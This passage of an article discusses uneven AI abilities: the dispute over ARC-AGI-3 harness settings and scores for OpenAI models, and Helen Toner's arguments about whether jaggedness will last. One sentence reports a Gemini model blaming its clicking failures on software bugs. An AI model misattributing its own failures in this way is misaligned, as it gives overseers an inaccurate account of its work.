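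That happened within six months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July.

### The harness dispute

OpenAI objected that the official harness had held GPT-5.6 Sol back by discarding the model's reasoning after every move. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test with a harness that keeps this reasoning and summarises older material when the model's working memory fills up. With this harness, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. It scored 38.3% overall, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

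François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but software designed for the benchmark is not. There is good reason for that rule, since Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness handmade for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet admitted that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons unfair, but considered this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and costs.

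ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning. Testing with the second harness also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
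| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the more generous harness with extended reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. Keeping track of what it had already worked out evidently helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move.

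The new model still made a bigger difference than the harness did. Moving from Sol to Astra added 55 points in the standard harness and 62 in the other, while changing the harness added 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. So AI caught up quickly on these games, but the early scores exaggerated how far behind it was, at least for OpenAI's models.

AI caught up with people on one test but still trailed far behind them on the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. As long as researchers can find new tasks that people do easily and AI does badly, AI's abilities will keep looking uneven on new benchmarks, even as its old weaknesses disappear.

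### Will jaggedness last?

Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI may keep improving and still be bad at important things. One of her reasons is that developers can check answers more easily for some tasks than for others. Planning three children's summer camps, for example, has no obvious reward signal. The rapid rise in scores on GDPval, where people judge the work, suggests that the difficulty of checking answers is less of a barrier than she expected.

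Another reason is that the context for a programming project is already text that a developer can give to a model. A colleague of Toner's who manages grants has to use several awkward websites, recognise which guidance is out of date, and know whom to call for an exception. The OSWorld 2.0 results support Toner's argument, because agents did worst when they had to find and keep track of facts that weren't in the instructions.

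Toner also expects AI to lag where people try to trick it. A customer-service agent or a military system may face people who want it to fail, unlike an AI assistant for scientists, whose users want it to succeed. Most benchmarks don't include an opponent, so this lag could persist without affecting their scores.

Her last reason is that cognitive and physical work differ, and the record of household robots supports this. She adds that the boundary between them isn't clear. An experienced scientist could advise a laboratory by video call, but the advice would draw on decades of building and repairing equipment by hand.

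Some of Toner's examples are already out of date. She described a Gemini model that couldn't click accurately and that attributed its failures to software bugs. By September 2026, the best models had largely overcome the clicking problem. A particular weakness can therefore disappear quickly even if the causes of unevenness remain.

How long the rest will last depends partly on how well models generalise. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2025 study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, such as a note that a few of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse with the added details. The article also cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks models generalise "dramatically worse than people". If he is right, each weakness needs its own training, and jaggedness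 will shrink mainly where developers think that training is worth paying for.

People who expect jaggedness to end often argue that AI will soon automate AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner accepts that they might be right. The argument is most convincing for tasks that AI can practise on computers, such as the ARC-AGI games, where automated researchers could build environments and run millions of attempts. It is less convincing for robots and laboratory work, where even a faster researcher has to wait for physical experiments.
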